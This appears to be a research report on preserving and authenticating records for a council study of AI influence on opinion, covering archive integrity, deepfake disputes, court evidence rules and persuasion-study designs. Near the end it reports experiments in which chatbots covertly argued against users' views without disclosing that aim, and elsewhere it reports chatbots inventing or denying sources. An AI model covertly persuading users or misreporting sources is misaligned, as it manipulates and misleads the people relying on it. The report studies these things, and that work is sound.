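In simulations by Maniatis and colleagues, even if a software flaw gave an attacker immediate control of a third of the libraries, years of further effort raised the chance that a reader would see a damaged copy by at most another 3.5%. The simulations didn't show the same protection against an attacker who controlled nearly all the libraries.

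AI systems are getting better at breaking into computer networks. This probably raises each keeper's own risk, because more people will be able to carry out an attack. It could raise the shared risk even more, because an attacker's AI agents can work on all five keepers at once and reuse any flaw they find. In 2003, Maniatis and colleagues were planning for internet worms that could attack from tens of thousands of computers, and they expected more powerful attacks to follow.

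One of the five copies should therefore be on a disk that is not connected to any network. Somebody has to check it from time to time, preferably on a computer that is also offline.

### Why archived web pages fail a simple hash check

Web pages are harder to compare than the panel file, which is a single file. In April 2018 the American television host Joy-Ann Reid claimed that somebody had inserted offensive posts into her old blog or the Internet Archive's copies of it. The Internet Archive denied that anyone had hacked its pages. *Archive Assisted Archival Fixity Verification Framework* (Aturban, Alam and colleagues, 2019) points out that an independent check on the archived pages would have made a stronger case. It proposes hashing archived pages as the archive displays them, publishing the hashes and saving them in several other archives.

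An archive may not display the same page the same way twice. For *Hashes are not suitable to verify fixity of the public archived web* (2023), Aturban, Klein and colleagues downloaded each of 16,627 archived pages from 17 public archives 39 times over 14 months. They excluded the banners that archives add and used the original, unmodified files where they could. Even so, 88% of the pages produced at least two different hashes, and 16% produced a new hash every time.

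Ordinary causes can explain this. A web page consists of many files, and a change in any of them changes the combined hash. One NASA page in the study had 201 images and 23 other files. A page's scripts may choose a different picture each time the page loads. A security service used by one archive disguised email addresses differently on each visit, and archive.today kept changing the web address it used for itself.

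Some of these changes affect what a reader sees. If an archive can't supply an image from the right date, it may use the copy closest to that date. In one case, a request for a page saved in August 2008 began to return a 2009 version with different contents. An evaluator who opens the council's March 2027 consultation page could therefore see a traffic chart from 2028. They should check the capture date of every important image as well as that of the page.

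The owner of the original website can sometimes exploit these gaps. If the archive never saved an image, the owner can put a new one at its address and ask the archive to capture it. The new image may then appear in the archive's old copy of the page. The Internet Archive has fixed some weaknesses of this general kind, but Aturban and colleagues say others remain.

It makes more sense to hash the stored file than the displayed page, because the file's hash doesn't depend on how a browser displays the page. Most web archives use a format called WARC, which keeps what the website's server sent, along with details of the capture. A newer format, WACZ, packages WARC files with an index.

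Outsiders usually can't do this check, because archives such as the Internet Archive don't let the public download their general WARC files. The council should make its own captures of important pages, hash and timestamp them the same day, and give them to all five keepers. It should also ask one of the keepers to capture each page separately, since the council could have edited its own file before hashing it. The two files will have different hashes because they contain different times and perhaps different advertisements, but the evaluator can compare the text.

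### News publishers that block the Internet Archive

The evaluator will also need copies of the local newspaper to check whether its coverage could explain a change in what residents say. The newspaper could close before 2032 or quietly edit its old articles.

Copies held by an outside archive can outlive a publication. The American online magazine Salon announced on 5 November 2026 that it was closing after 31 years. *Salon's closure and its 250,000 articles in the Wayback Machine* (2026) reports that more than 250,000 of its articles remain available in the Wayback Machine, whatever happens to Salon's own website.

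More publishers are trying to prevent such copies. For their Nieman Lab analysis, *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive's access*, Deck and Tameez (2026) examined the website files that list what automated collectors should leave alone. In January they found 241 news sites that excluded at least one of the Internet Archive's collecting bots. In May they found 382, of which 342 were local.

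heise's *More and more news sites are blocking the Wayback Machine* describes this as a rise of more than 50% in a few months. The true rise may be smaller. Deck and Tameez looked for more of the Archive's bots in May than in January and checked extra sites by hand, so some of the additional 141 sites may have been blocking the Archive all along. The Archive says that it doesn't use one of the bots on their list, and a site that excludes only that one isn't blocking anything.

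The sample can't show how common blocking is worldwide, because 93% of the sites are American. USA Today Co. owned about 80% of the sites in the January count, so that count largely reflects one company's policy. This concentration is also the reason to worry about local news, because one decision at a head office can stop outsiders from archiving newspapers in many towns at once.

The publishers want AI companies to ask permission and pay for the articles they train on, and several are suing OpenAI and Microsoft over this. The publishers see the free copies in the Wayback Machine as a way for AI companies to get around the blocks on the publishers' own sites. The head of The Atlantic has said that anything in the Wayback Machine will end up with the big AI companies and many smaller developers.

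The Internet Archive replies that it limits how fast anyone can download pages, filters traffic and responds to new kinds of scraping. Its terms allow use of the collections only for scholarship and research. It also says that publishers have acted out of fear, since none has been able to show Nieman Lab that an AI company took its articles from the Wayback Machine.

That last point is weaker than it sounds, because a publisher can't see who downloads pages from the Internet Archive's servers and would have little direct evidence even if scraping were common. The Archive can see much more, and it could let an independent auditor examine its logs.

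Publishers that rely on these exclusion files may keep out the library but not the scrapers. Critics complain that many AI companies ignore the files, while the Internet Archive seems to be obeying them in the recent cases. Techdirt's *Blocking The Internet Archive Won't Stop AI* (2026) compares blocking to a newspaper publisher forbidding libraries to keep its paper. The comparison is fair about the loss to history, but a library's paper copies were much harder to duplicate in bulk than archived web pages are.

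Even without blocking, a lot of the web disappears. The Internet Archive cites a Pew study in which 38% of web pages from 2013 were no longer accessible a decade later. In its own analysis, the Archive found that the Wayback Machine had saved only about 15% of the vanished pages in Pew's sample.

### Compromises between publishers and archives

Publishers and archives don't have to choose between a free public copy and no copy. There are at least three other arrangements:

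| Arrangement | What protects the publisher | What the evaluator can do in 2032 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal deposit, in which the law entitles national libraries to a copy | Readers often have to visit a library and can't copy in bulk | Read the article, if they can get to the library |
| Delayed access | The article stays out of the public archive while it is news | Read almost everything from 2027 |
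| Dark archive, which keeps copies closed to readers | Nobody can read the copy until a set event, such as the publisher's closure | Nothing, unless that event has happened |

Legal deposit is very useful to the evaluator because publishers can't opt out. In Britain, it has covered websites since 2013. But the copies are all under one legal system, usually in libraries that depend on the same government for money, so they are closer to one keeper than to several.

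Portugal's national web archive opens its copies to the public a year after collecting them. A delay like this wouldn't hinder an evaluator who consults the copies five years later. It would protect newspaper subscriptions fairly well, but not the market for training data, because year-old articles are still very useful for training AI.

LOCKSS criticises dark archives because nobody can be confident that unread files are still intact, but this doesn't apply to every dark archive. CLOCKSS releases its content only after a "trigger event", but its machines keep checking the copies until then. The main difficulty for an evaluator is that CLOCKSS may never release its copies of a newspaper's old articles if the newspaper edits them but stays in business.

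A dark archive could help by publishing a hash of each article's text every day. An evaluator who found an old copy on a resident's computer could then confirm that the newspaper had published those words. The hash has to cover only the text, since the resident's copy will have different advertisements. Publishing the hashes would not give AI companies any text to train on.

For the panel study, legal deposit with published hashes looks like the best of these options. The publisher still controls bulk copying, and the evaluator gets a copy that the publisher can't withdraw.

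### When a government removes its own data

Official records can disappear as well. In early 2025, American federal agencies took down thousands of web pages and some data sets after President Trump issued executive orders. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention removed data from a long-running survey of health risks among high-school students. On 11 February a federal judge ordered health agencies to restore pages that doctors had been using.

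Outsiders had already copied much of the material. The End of Term Web Archive has saved federal websites around the end of presidential terms since 2008. In the same month as the court order, Harvard Law School's Library Innovation Lab released copies of more than 311,000 data sets that the government had listed on its Data.gov site.

The court could order an agency to restore a page, but readers still needed an outside copy to check that the restored page matched the old one. The rescue was also limited, because automated collectors often miss data that appears only after somebody fills in a search form, and archives cannot save answers to a survey that an agency cancels before it takes place.

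The city's collision log is in a similar position. A new council elected in 2029 could take it offline for an ordinary reason, such as a website redesign. If the five keepers receive the log every month from 2027, the evaluator would lose at most the last few weeks of entries.

### Deleting personal data without losing the evidence

Keeping many copies makes it harder to delete the opinions of residents on the panel. R-0417, for example, may decide in 2029 that the council should no longer hold theirs. European data protection law gives people a right to have personal data erased, with exceptions for public-interest archiving and research where erasure would seriously damage the work. Before the first interview, the council should find out whether an exception applies and tell residents what it can and can't delete.

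A checking system like LOCKSS can make deletion harder. If the city archive deletes R-0417's answer and the other four keepers don't, the software will detect the missing answer as damage at the next poll and restore it. The keepers need an agreed deletion procedure in which all five receive a signed instruction and carry it out together.

Another method is to encrypt each resident's answer with its own key before sending the file to the keepers. To delete an answer, the council has that answer's key destroyed. Nobody can then read the answer, but the encrypted file stays the same, so the keepers can go on comparing copies.

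The keys then need as much protection as the answers did. Cryptographers can split a key into five shares so that any three can rebuild it and any two are useless. The key would survive if two keepers lost their shares, but three would have to destroy theirs to delete an answer. If somebody breaks the encryption in 2050, however, they could read answers that residents thought were gone. For the most sensitive answers, the council should give all five keepers only hashes, made with the random salts described earlier, and keep the text in one or two places where staff can actually delete it.

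Deletions can also distort the baseline. Suppose the 500 heavy users gave the closure an average of 3.4 out of 5, and then 20 who answered 5 withdraw. The average falls to 3.33, although nobody has changed their mind. The council can prevent this by calculating the main totals soon after the interviews, giving every keeper a copy, and publicly logging the date and number of later deletions.

The council should not publish a new total after each withdrawal. The 500 scores add up to 1,700. If one resident withdraws and the council announces that the remaining scores add up to 1,695, anyone who knows who withdrew can work out that this person answered 5.

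## Checking a disputed record

People also dispute records that nobody planned to keep, which may lack the protection of hashes, timestamps and spare copies. Suppose a 40-second video spreads among residents in March 2032 with the caption "Council meeting, 9 March 2027". In it, the chair of the transport committee says, "We will close the street whatever the panel says." The chair calls the video an AI fake, and the file has no Content Credentials.

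The evaluator has to know whether the video is genuine. If residents saw the chair say this in 2027, some of them may have turned against the closure because they were annoyed with the council. An evaluator who wrongly dismissed the video as fake might instead blame a chatbot for their opposition.

### The order of work

The evaluator should first find out where the file came from, then study the picture. A copy that people have downloaded and reposted several times has usually lost metadata and sharpness, so studying it closely is often a waste of time. Starting with the picture also led people to think they saw a sixth finger on Netanyahu's hand.

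| Step | If it succeeds | If it fails | If the evidence is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the earliest copy | No tool newer than that copy can have made the record | The early copy differs from the one in circulation, so somebody changed something | This means little, because archives never save most videos |
| Establish identity | The record belongs to a particular event, and perhaps to a known maker | It shows something else, such as an older meeting with a new caption | The later steps have to carry more weight |
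| Test integrity and date | The file has stayed the same since the date of its hash or timestamp | The file has changed, perhaps only because somebody converted it | Compare it with other copies, frame by frame if necessary |
| Reconstruct custody | Nobody who held it had both a motive and a chance to alter it | Somebody did, which is a reason to look harder | A gap leaves room for tampering but isn't evidence of it |
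| Examine the content | The details fit, as they also would in a good fake | Some detail is impossible for that date, unless it has an innocent explanation | The picture is too poor to judge |
| Seek independent corroboration | A source that could not have copied the record agrees with it | A reliable source contradicts it | This depends on whether such a source would normally exist |

The last step is to write down what remains unknown.

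An event's absence from a record is stronger evidence that it didn't happen when the record usually includes events of that kind. If the council's minutes mention 90% of votes but only 10% of spoken remarks, a vote's absence from the minutes lowers the odds that it took place by 90%, while a remark's absence lowers the odds that somebody made it by only 10%.

The Trust in Archives Initiative's *AI Toolkit for Archives* (2026) includes due-diligence questions about authenticity, which give archivists some help in deciding whether to accept a recording. The best time to ask them is when somebody offers the file, because the supplier can still say who filmed it and may still have the original, whereas by 2032 the evaluator may not be able to find the supplier.

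### The video of the council meeting

The evaluator searches several web archives for the caption, the quotation and stills from the video, and finds two early copies. The university library captured a campaign group's page with the same 40-second clip on 12 March 2027. An archive abroad captured a local newspaper page with a three-minute version on 20 March. So nobody fabricated the clip in 2032 to embarrass the chair, but someone could have done so in 2027, when tools for making convincing fakes already existed.

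In the longer version, the chair continues after "says" with "if the gas main fails its inspection, because we'd have to dig up the road anyway." People in the city have been arguing about whether AI made the video, but who cut it may be more important.

The evaluator uses the council's calendar to identify the meeting in the video. The transport committee met on 9 March, and the shopping street was item 6 on the agenda. In the longer version, a screen behind the chair shows "Item 6". The person who filmed the video is still unidentified, because the newspaper credited it to "a reader" and the campaign group named nobody.

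The university library hashed and timestamped its capture on the day, and the hash still matches. The archive abroad published no hash, so the evaluator has only the archive's word that the longer version is unchanged, which is not quite enough after the archive.today affair. The two videos differ in length and compression, so their hashes can't match each other. But when the evaluator lines the videos up, the 40 seconds they share match frame by frame.

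This shows that the two copies come from the same recording, or that one was made from the other. They therefore count as one piece of evidence for what the chair said, even though two archives saved them. Two recordings of the chair from different seats in the room would have been much stronger evidence, since a forger would have had to fake both and make every gesture match.

Custody is the weakest part of the case. Nobody can account for the recording between the meeting on 9 March and the first capture on 12 March, and three days is plenty of time to make a fake. The council deleted its own recording in 2029, but its deletion log shows that it deletes all meeting recordings after two years and that it deleted every other recording from March 2027 in the same week. The evaluator would have had good reason for suspicion if only this one had been missing.

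The content fits the claimed place and time. The room has the right furniture, and the windows are dark, as they should be at half past seven on a March evening. This is only weak evidence that the record is authentic, because a forger with a photograph of the room could have got these details right too. Sunlight in the windows would have been much stronger evidence against the record.

The best corroboration is the draft minutes, which the clerk emailed to 15 people on 11 March, the day before the earliest known copy of the video. According to the draft, the chair said that the closure would go ahead regardless of the panel's view if the gas main failed its inspection. The clerk probably didn't take this from the video, which, as far as anyone knows, was not yet public. A forger could have taken it from the draft, but only by obtaining one of those 15 emails. The published minutes, which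 the committee approved in April, would have been weaker evidence, because by then everyone involved could have seen the video.

The evaluator could also question people who sat in the public gallery. These witnesses should describe the meeting before they see either version, because afterwards they may remember the video better than the meeting itself.

| Statement | Conclusion | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
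| The 40-second clip existed by 12 March 2027 | Practically certain | The timestamped capture still matches its hash |
| The chair spoke these words at the meeting | Very likely | The draft minutes agree, and few people could have made a video to match them |
| The clip leaves out a condition that changes the meaning | Very likely | The longer version and the draft minutes both include it |
| AI made or altered the clip | Unlikely | Nothing points to it, but there is no original to compare |
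| Who filmed the meeting, and who cut the clip | Unknown | Neither web page names anyone |
| What the chair said before the longer version begins | Unknown | The council deleted its recording |

A journalist would do better to report that the chair very probably said the words in the clip, and that it stops mid-sentence, before an important condition, than to give a one-word verdict. "Fake" is probably wrong, and "genuine" would mislead viewers about what the chair said in full. The evaluator should also publish what evidence would change these grades. For example, the original file from the phone would settle most of the doubts, and proof that one of the 15 recipients had used AI to make videos of councillors would raise some new doubts.

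### Why an AI detector can't decide the matter

An AI detector is a program that estimates whether a file is synthetic. Uploading a disputed clip to one would take a minute, so many people would do that first and check nothing else.

Suppose 2% of the files an archive receives are fake, and a detector is right 95% of the time on both real and fake files. Out of 10,000 files, 200 are fake, and the detector flags 190 of them. It also flags 490 of the 9,800 real ones. So it flags 680 files, and only 28% of them are fake. An archivist who rejected every flagged file would throw away more than two real records for each fake.

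A disputed video is not a random file, though. If 30% of the videos that people dispute are fake, 89% of the flagged ones will be. The trouble is that nobody knows the true share, and the detector's 95% may not apply either. A detector learns from examples. If the developer measured its accuracy on files from the same generators, the figure says little about a newer generator or a clip that a messaging app has compressed three times. Suppose that on such files the detector catches only 60% of fakes and wrongly flags 20% of real ones:

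| Detector | Flagged files that are fake, if 2% of all files are | If 30% of all files are |
|---|---|---|
| Right 95% of the time on both kinds | 28% | 89% |
| Catches 60% of fakes, flags 20% of real files | 6% | 56% |

This drop can be large. The text detectors that Wang, Mamaev and Leckie tried on survey answers were almost useless at catching imitations of a particular respondent. Results for text don't carry over directly to video, but anyone who relies on a detector should still ask for its error rates on files like the disputed one. If nobody has measured them, its result is very weak evidence.

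Trying more detectors may not help. If ten detectors each wrongly flag 5% of real files and their mistakes are independent, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will flag a real video. Somebody who wants to discredit the video can publish that result and leave out the others. If the detectors were trained on the same examples, their mistakes won't be independent, and their agreement will be weaker evidence than it seems.

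Some people in the industry expect detection to get worse. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Shira Anderson, policy counsel at OpenAI, told a meeting of American rule-makers on 15 October 2026 that she did not believe any scientific method would be able to detect AI images in the future. This was one panellist's prediction, and Anderson's work includes content provenance, the main alternative to detection. But the admission also went against the interest of her employer, which makes such images. Researchers are still working on detectors. Northwestern Buffett's *AI and Authenticity in Courts* describes a system, launched in 2024, that combines software with human analysis and has helped journalists around the world.

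The main problem with the council video was that somebody had shortened a real sentence. They did it without AI, so even a perfect detector would have passed the clip as real.

### When an AI system does the searching

The evaluator in 2032 will probably ask an AI system to look for the early copies, which is sensible because it can search far more pages than a person can. But the system's answer is not evidence about the record.

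Waddington's sessions with ChatGPT, which she described on the Royal Historical Society's blog in November 2026, show why. The chatbot first named the wrong author for *Der Giftpilz*, an antisemitic children's book from 1938. After she corrected it, it supplied a reference to the book from Goebbels' diary, then later denied that reference. In another session it recommended a supposedly scholarly resource that was actually a neo-Nazi edition with a tribute to the publisher.

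If Waddington had asked only in the session that produced the denial, she would have had no reason to look for the diary entry. False denials are harder to catch than invented references, because people who search for an invented reference won't find it, while people given a false denial usually don't search at all. Waddington caught the mistakes because she already knew the subject, and she observes that the people who can spot such failures are those who need the tool least.

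Her other sessions produced other kinds of error. Gemini attributed a passage from *Mein Kampf* to a book by the military writer Liddell Hart and invented a plausible context for it. Another system began reading the record of a 1939 conference between Hitler and his commanders, identified its title and date, then stopped and returned a message that it could not process the document. An evaluator who used such a system to search a folder might conclude that the folder held nothing of interest.

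Waddington isn't hostile to these tools, one of which led her to Japanese foreign ministry records she hadn't known about. One historian's sessions can't show how often newer systems fail, but even a lower error rate wouldn't remove the need to check, because a wrong answer looks the same as a right one.

Archivists have to do some of the checking when readers ask for documents with invented catalogue numbers, the problem that led to the Red Cross notice. Suppose a resident asks the city archive for file TC/2027/118, which a chatbot has described as the minutes of a secret meeting with a bus company. If the series for 2027 ends at number 96, the archivist can answer in a minute. If number 118 is a real file about bicycle racks, the archivist has to open it, and the resident may suspect that somebody has swapped the contents. A list of the series that the archive hashed and published in 2027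 would help to settle whether anyone had.

The evaluator can use an AI system safely by always going back to the stored source:

1. Save the question, the whole answer, the date, and the name and version of the system.
2. Treat every reference in the answer as a lead. Look it up in the catalogue of the institution that is supposed to hold it, and don't rely on the link.
3. Open the stored source and read the passage, along with enough of what surrounds it to see whether the system has cut a sentence short.
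4. Check whose edition or copy it is.
5. Quote and cite the stored source, never the system's summary of it.
6. If the system finds nothing, or denies that something exists, search the catalogue anyway and ask an archivist.
7. If the archivist can't find the item either, record which series they searched and when. Don't conclude that it never existed or that somebody is hiding it.

Nobody can check every document against its source when there are thousands. Suppose the evaluator asks a system to find every objection to the closure in 4,000 letters, and it finds none after June 2027. The evaluator could first test the system on 20 letters that are known to contain objections. If it finds 16, it has about a 20% chance of missing any single real objection. The evaluator should then read a random sample of the letters that the system passed over.

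### How courts handle claims that evidence is fake

Courts need a rule for which side loses when the evidence is inconclusive. A judge has to decide whether to let a jury see a video, and can't leave the question open for years as a historian can.

Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a side that offers a video in an American federal court needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the video is what that side claims. Testimony from a witness who knows the scene is usually enough, and the jury then decides whether the video is authentic. Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) presents a forthcoming article arguing that this process depends on an unstated assumption that judges and jurors can tell real media from synthetic media well enough for it to work. Weak results in tests of spotting fakes give good reason to doubt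 this assumption.

State courts have similar rules. *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (Brown, 2026) describes an Iowa case, *State v. Amyda*, in which a woman received a video of a man sexually abusing her while she slept. She recognised her bedroom, her clothes and a tattoo on the man's hand. The police never found the device that recorded it. The defence pointed to well-known deepfakes but had no evidence that anyone had manipulated this video, and the Iowa Supreme Court upheld the conviction. A rule that required the original device would have made the video useless as evidence, even though the person who filmed it had good reason to get rid of the device.

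Lawyers can also try to make a jury doubt recordings in general. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) cites two cases in which courts resisted this. In one, a judge refused to let the defence demonstrate how easy it is to fake a text message, because nothing connected the demonstration to the case. In the other, a court reversed a judgment for the defendant because the defence lawyer had called the plaintiff's videos "manufactured" without basis. In a trial Mitchell describes in an article for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, however, the court let the defence ask a government agent whether AI had manipulated a video, although the defence lawyer could offer no support for the idea.

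Furman is a federal judge who chairs the committee that drafts changes to these rules. The committee has prepared a possible **Rule 901(c)** on deepfakes. A party that calls an item an AI fabrication would have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. If it did, the other side would have to persuade the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic.

A judge who sees a 40% chance that a video is authentic can admit it today if a reasonable jury might take a more favourable view. Under the second step of the draft rule, the judge would have to exclude it once the challenger had passed the first step. The draft's explanatory note adds that testimony from a witness with knowledge would not ordinarily be enough at the second step, since a good fake can fool such a witness too. The Iowa result would probably have been the same under the draft rule, because the defence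 had nothing to offer at the first step.

Suppose a shopkeeper sues the council in 2028 over lost trade and offers the 40-second clip as evidence. Under the draft rule, the chair couldn't force an inquiry just by calling the clip a fake. But Brinsa reports that the committee's reporter, the law professor Daniel Capra, has proposed a list of eight facts that could support a challenge. The chair could point to three of them: a missing original file, a gap in custody and unexplained edits. The shopkeeper would then need the timestamped copy, the longer version and the clerk's draft, which would probably be enough. If no archive had saved the clip, the shopkeeper might well lose even though the video is genuine.

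The burden of proof matters to both sides. If merely alleging that a recording was fake forced the other side to prove it authentic, a rich defendant could make every phone recording expensive to use, and court procedure would help liars dismiss real evidence as fake (the liar's dividend). But if challengers had to prove fabrication, someone framed by a good fake would need evidence that only the forger has. Brinsa describes a federal case in Texas in which prosecutors indicted a person based on audiovisual material that a confidential informant had fabricated, with or without AI. The government later dropped the case. Capra's list would help some people in that position because it includes independent evidence that contradicts the item, such as proof that the accused was somewhere else.

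Prosecutors have the opposite problem when the alleged crime is making a deepfake, because they must prove that the content is synthetic. Sandle (2026), in *New Hampshire deepfake acquittal highlights evidentiary gap*, uses the acquittal in that state's first deepfake prosecution to show how hard this can be. One court could therefore refuse to admit a video as genuine even if another court had too little proof that it was fake to convict its maker.

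There is a reasonable case for leaving Rule 901 unchanged. In a January 2026 survey of federal judges, only 15 of the 931 who replied, or 1.6%, said that a party had challenged a recording or photograph in their court as a deepfake. Starling Lab (2026) presents an argument against a stricter standard, partly because it is unclear what one would stop, and notes that lawyers can already challenge an item's provenance and custody. However, the survey counts only fakes that somebody suspected, and fewer than half of the judges replied. The committee learned of the Texas fabrication only because one judge mentioned it in the survey.

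The committee's other proposal, **Rule 707**, covers evidence that everyone agrees came from an AI system, such as a program's comparison of two works of art. If one side offered such output without an expert witness, the output would have to meet the reliability standards that apply to experts. A detector's finding about a video would presumably fall under this rule. Under the note to the revised draft, judges should consider whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to those of the case, and whether others can reproduce or audit its output. Journalists could usefully ask the same questions about a detector.

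Neither rule is in force. The committee published Rule 707 for comment in August 2025, but on 7 May 2026 it decided not to publish a revised version for a second round of comment yet. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that month that the rule could not take effect for more than three years. Rule 901(c) is still a working draft that the committee has not approved. According to Furman's report, the committee wants to keep the text ready because rulemaking is slow and deepfakes may become common in court. The project's prospects look poor after the October meeting's panel on deepfakes. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" it.

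Canadian judges have new guidance on deepfake claims but no new law. Lee (2026), in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*, explains that the council tells judges not to accept a claim of fakery merely because the technology exists, and not to dismiss it out of hand, but to decide it on the rest of the evidence. It cites a 2025 Ontario case in which the court accepted that deepfakes were improving but rejected unsupported claims that police body-camera footage had been manipulated. Ontario may go further. According to Wilbur (2026), in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*, a committee there is drafting civil rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes and expected to have the text in November 2026.

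## Using the records to measure AI influence

By 2032 the evaluator has two rounds of panel answers and good evidence that nobody has altered the first. Among heavy AI users, support for closing the shopping street (an answer of 4 or 5) rose from 50% in January 2027 to 58% in January 2032. Among residents who never used an assistant, it rose from 50% to 53%.

The 8-point rise among heavy users doesn't show that AI changed anybody's mind. The city may have opened a tram line in 2030 that made it easier to shop without a car, or petrol may have doubled in price. Either could have raised support without any influence from AI.

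### Three designs and their assumptions

To say that AI caused a change, the evaluator has to estimate what the same people would have thought without it. Nobody can observe that, so each method uses something else in its place:

| Design | What the evaluator compares | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after | Heavy users in 2027 and in 2032 | Without AI, their support would have stayed at 50% |
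| Comparison group | The change among heavy users and the change among non-users | Without AI, both groups would have changed by the same amount |
| Randomised experiment | People who got an AI system by chance and people who didn't | Only chance decided who got it, neither group lost a different kind of person, and the groups didn't influence each other |

Comparing people's views before and after they talk to an AI can mislead, even when both answers are given in the same afternoon. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two studies with 3,208 participants, who gave their view on a political topic, discussed it with a language model that tried to persuade them, and then gave their view again. The model always argued against the first answer, except with people near the middle of the scale. Suppose somebody whose usual view is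 75 out of 100 happens to answer 90. The model argues for a lower number, and the person then answers 75. The model appears to have moved them 15 points, although they would have answered 75 anyway.

For reasons like this, the researchers don't treat the change between the two answers as a measure of persuasion alone. But they trust the comparison between people who saw a warning about AI persuasion and people who didn't, because any drift back towards people's usual views should be the same in both groups.

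A comparison group serves a similar purpose for the panel. If the tram line raised everyone's support by 3 points, that rise appears in the non-users' answers, and subtracting it from the heavy users' 8-point rise leaves 5 points. Economists call this method **difference in differences**. The groups can start with different opinions, but the method works only if their opinions would have changed by the same amount without the AI.

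### How precise the panel's estimate is

The 5-point estimate comes from four percentages, each with its own sampling error. If the evaluator treats the two rounds as independent samples of 500 people per group, the standard error of the estimate is:

√[(0.50 × 0.50 + 0.58 × 0.42 + 0.50 × 0.50 + 0.53 × 0.47) / 500] = 0.045, or 4.5 points

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 9 points either way, so the data are compatible with effects ranging from a drop in support of about 4 points to a rise of about 14. The council can't report either that AI changed opinion or that it made no difference.

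To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect, a study needs a standard error no larger than the effect divided by 2.8 (1.96 for the 95% level plus 0.84 for the 80% chance). For a 1-percentage-point effect, that is 0.01 / 2.8. With support near 50%, the standard error is about 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of people per group in each round, so *n* has to be (2.8 / 0.01)², or about 78,000. A city with 300,000 adults, of whom 20% never use AI, has only 60,000 non-users, which is fewer than the study needs.

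Interviewing the same people twice helps a lot, because much of the sampling error in the first round then cancels out in the second. If the two answers have a correlation of *r*, the required number falls to (1 − *r*) times the original:

| Who answers in 2032 | Margin with 500 people per group | People per group needed to detect 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| Different people | ±9 points | 78,000 |
| The same people, correlation 0.5 | ±6 points | 39,000 |
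| The same people, correlation 0.8 | ±4 points | 16,000 |

The council interviews the same people each time, so the first row overstates the uncertainty if nobody drops out. With a correlation of 0.8, the interval would run from about 1 to 9 points and exclude zero. But with support near 50%, a correlation of 0.8 means that only about one resident in ten changes sides in five years, which seems low for a dispute about a street. If a third of the panel has dropped out, the margin is nearly 5 points even at that correlation. The evaluator should calculate the real correlation from the stored answers, which is possible only if the resident codes from 2027 still match those from 2032.

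Counting supporters also misses changes in how strongly people hold their views. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, distinguish a **belief switch**, in which someone changes sides, from a **belief shift**, in which their conviction gets stronger or weaker. They had 304 Americans rate factual claims and opinions on a slider before and after reading an AI response. Detailed responses in a moderately confident tone produced the largest changes overall. Highly confident responses also shifted beliefs but caused fewer switches, so counting only switches would have underestimated their influence. The evaluator should therefore report the panel's average on the five-point scale as well as the percentage in favour.

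### Self-selection and influence through other people

Residents on the panel also decided for themselves whether to use AI, a problem that a larger sample wouldn't fix. Heavy users may be younger and more likely to live in flats without parking. As parking got scarcer, they might have come to favour the closure faster than non-users, whatever their assistants told them. Both groups started at 50%, but their views could still have changed at different rates without AI.

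Researchers usually test this by checking whether the groups' opinions changed by similar amounts before the cause was present. The council can't, because its heavy users were already consulting assistants in 2027. It could instead look at a question on which assistants have probably had little influence, such as whether the library should open on Sundays. If heavy users moved 5 points further than non-users on that question too, the extra 5 points on the street question would probably reflect some general difference between the groups.

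Some non-users will also start using AI during the study, which shrinks the measured difference. Suppose using an assistant raises support by 10 points, and half of the 2027 non-users take one up soon afterwards. Their support rises by 10 points too, which lifts their group's average by 5, so the measured difference is only 5 points. Dropping the new users from the comparison group would create a different bias, since the people who still avoid AI in 2032 may be unusual in other ways.

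AI also influences people who never use a chatbot. A heavy user may repeat an assistant's argument to a neighbour, or a reporter may use an assistant to write an article. If AI raised support by 7 points among heavy users and by 2 points among the non-users they talked to, the evaluator would again find a difference of 5. If it raised support by 7 points in both groups, the evaluator would find no difference. The panel therefore measures the extra effect of using AI directly and could miss a large effect on the whole city.

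A randomised experiment would deal with self-selection. The council can't forbid residents to use AI for five years, but it could offer free subscriptions to a random half of the non-users who are willing to take part. Suppose the offer raises the share using an assistant by 40 percentage points, and support for the closure ends up 2 points higher in that half than in the other. Dividing 2 by 0.4 gives an effect of 5 points on the people who used AI because of the offer, provided the offer didn't change opinions of the council's plans in some other way.

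To capture influence between neighbours, the council would have to make the offer to whole neighbourhoods. This makes the estimate less precise because neighbours resemble one another. If neighbours' opinions have a correlation of 0.05, the formula given earlier for raters who share a source implies that 1,000 people in 40 neighbourhoods provide as much information as about 455 independent people.

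### Open and covert persuasion

Researchers have run large randomised experiments on AI persuasion, mostly using conversations in which the AI openly argues for something. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with ordinary people, professional canvassers and world championship debaters in 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, even when the experts chose their issues and prepared in advance. They were also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children. Much of their advantage seems to come from supplying more information faster, because experts who had practised against the AI could match it when it had to write at human speed and length.

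A resident who asks an assistant about bus times isn't in that kind of conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to everyday use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks:

| Group | Chatbot | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Covert | Argued against the person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, without revealing this aim | 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point |
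| Ordinary | Unmodified | The comparison |
| Open | Unmodified, followed by one openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points |

One open conversation influenced people far more than eight weeks of covert argument. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, since a chatbot can't force its users into a debate.

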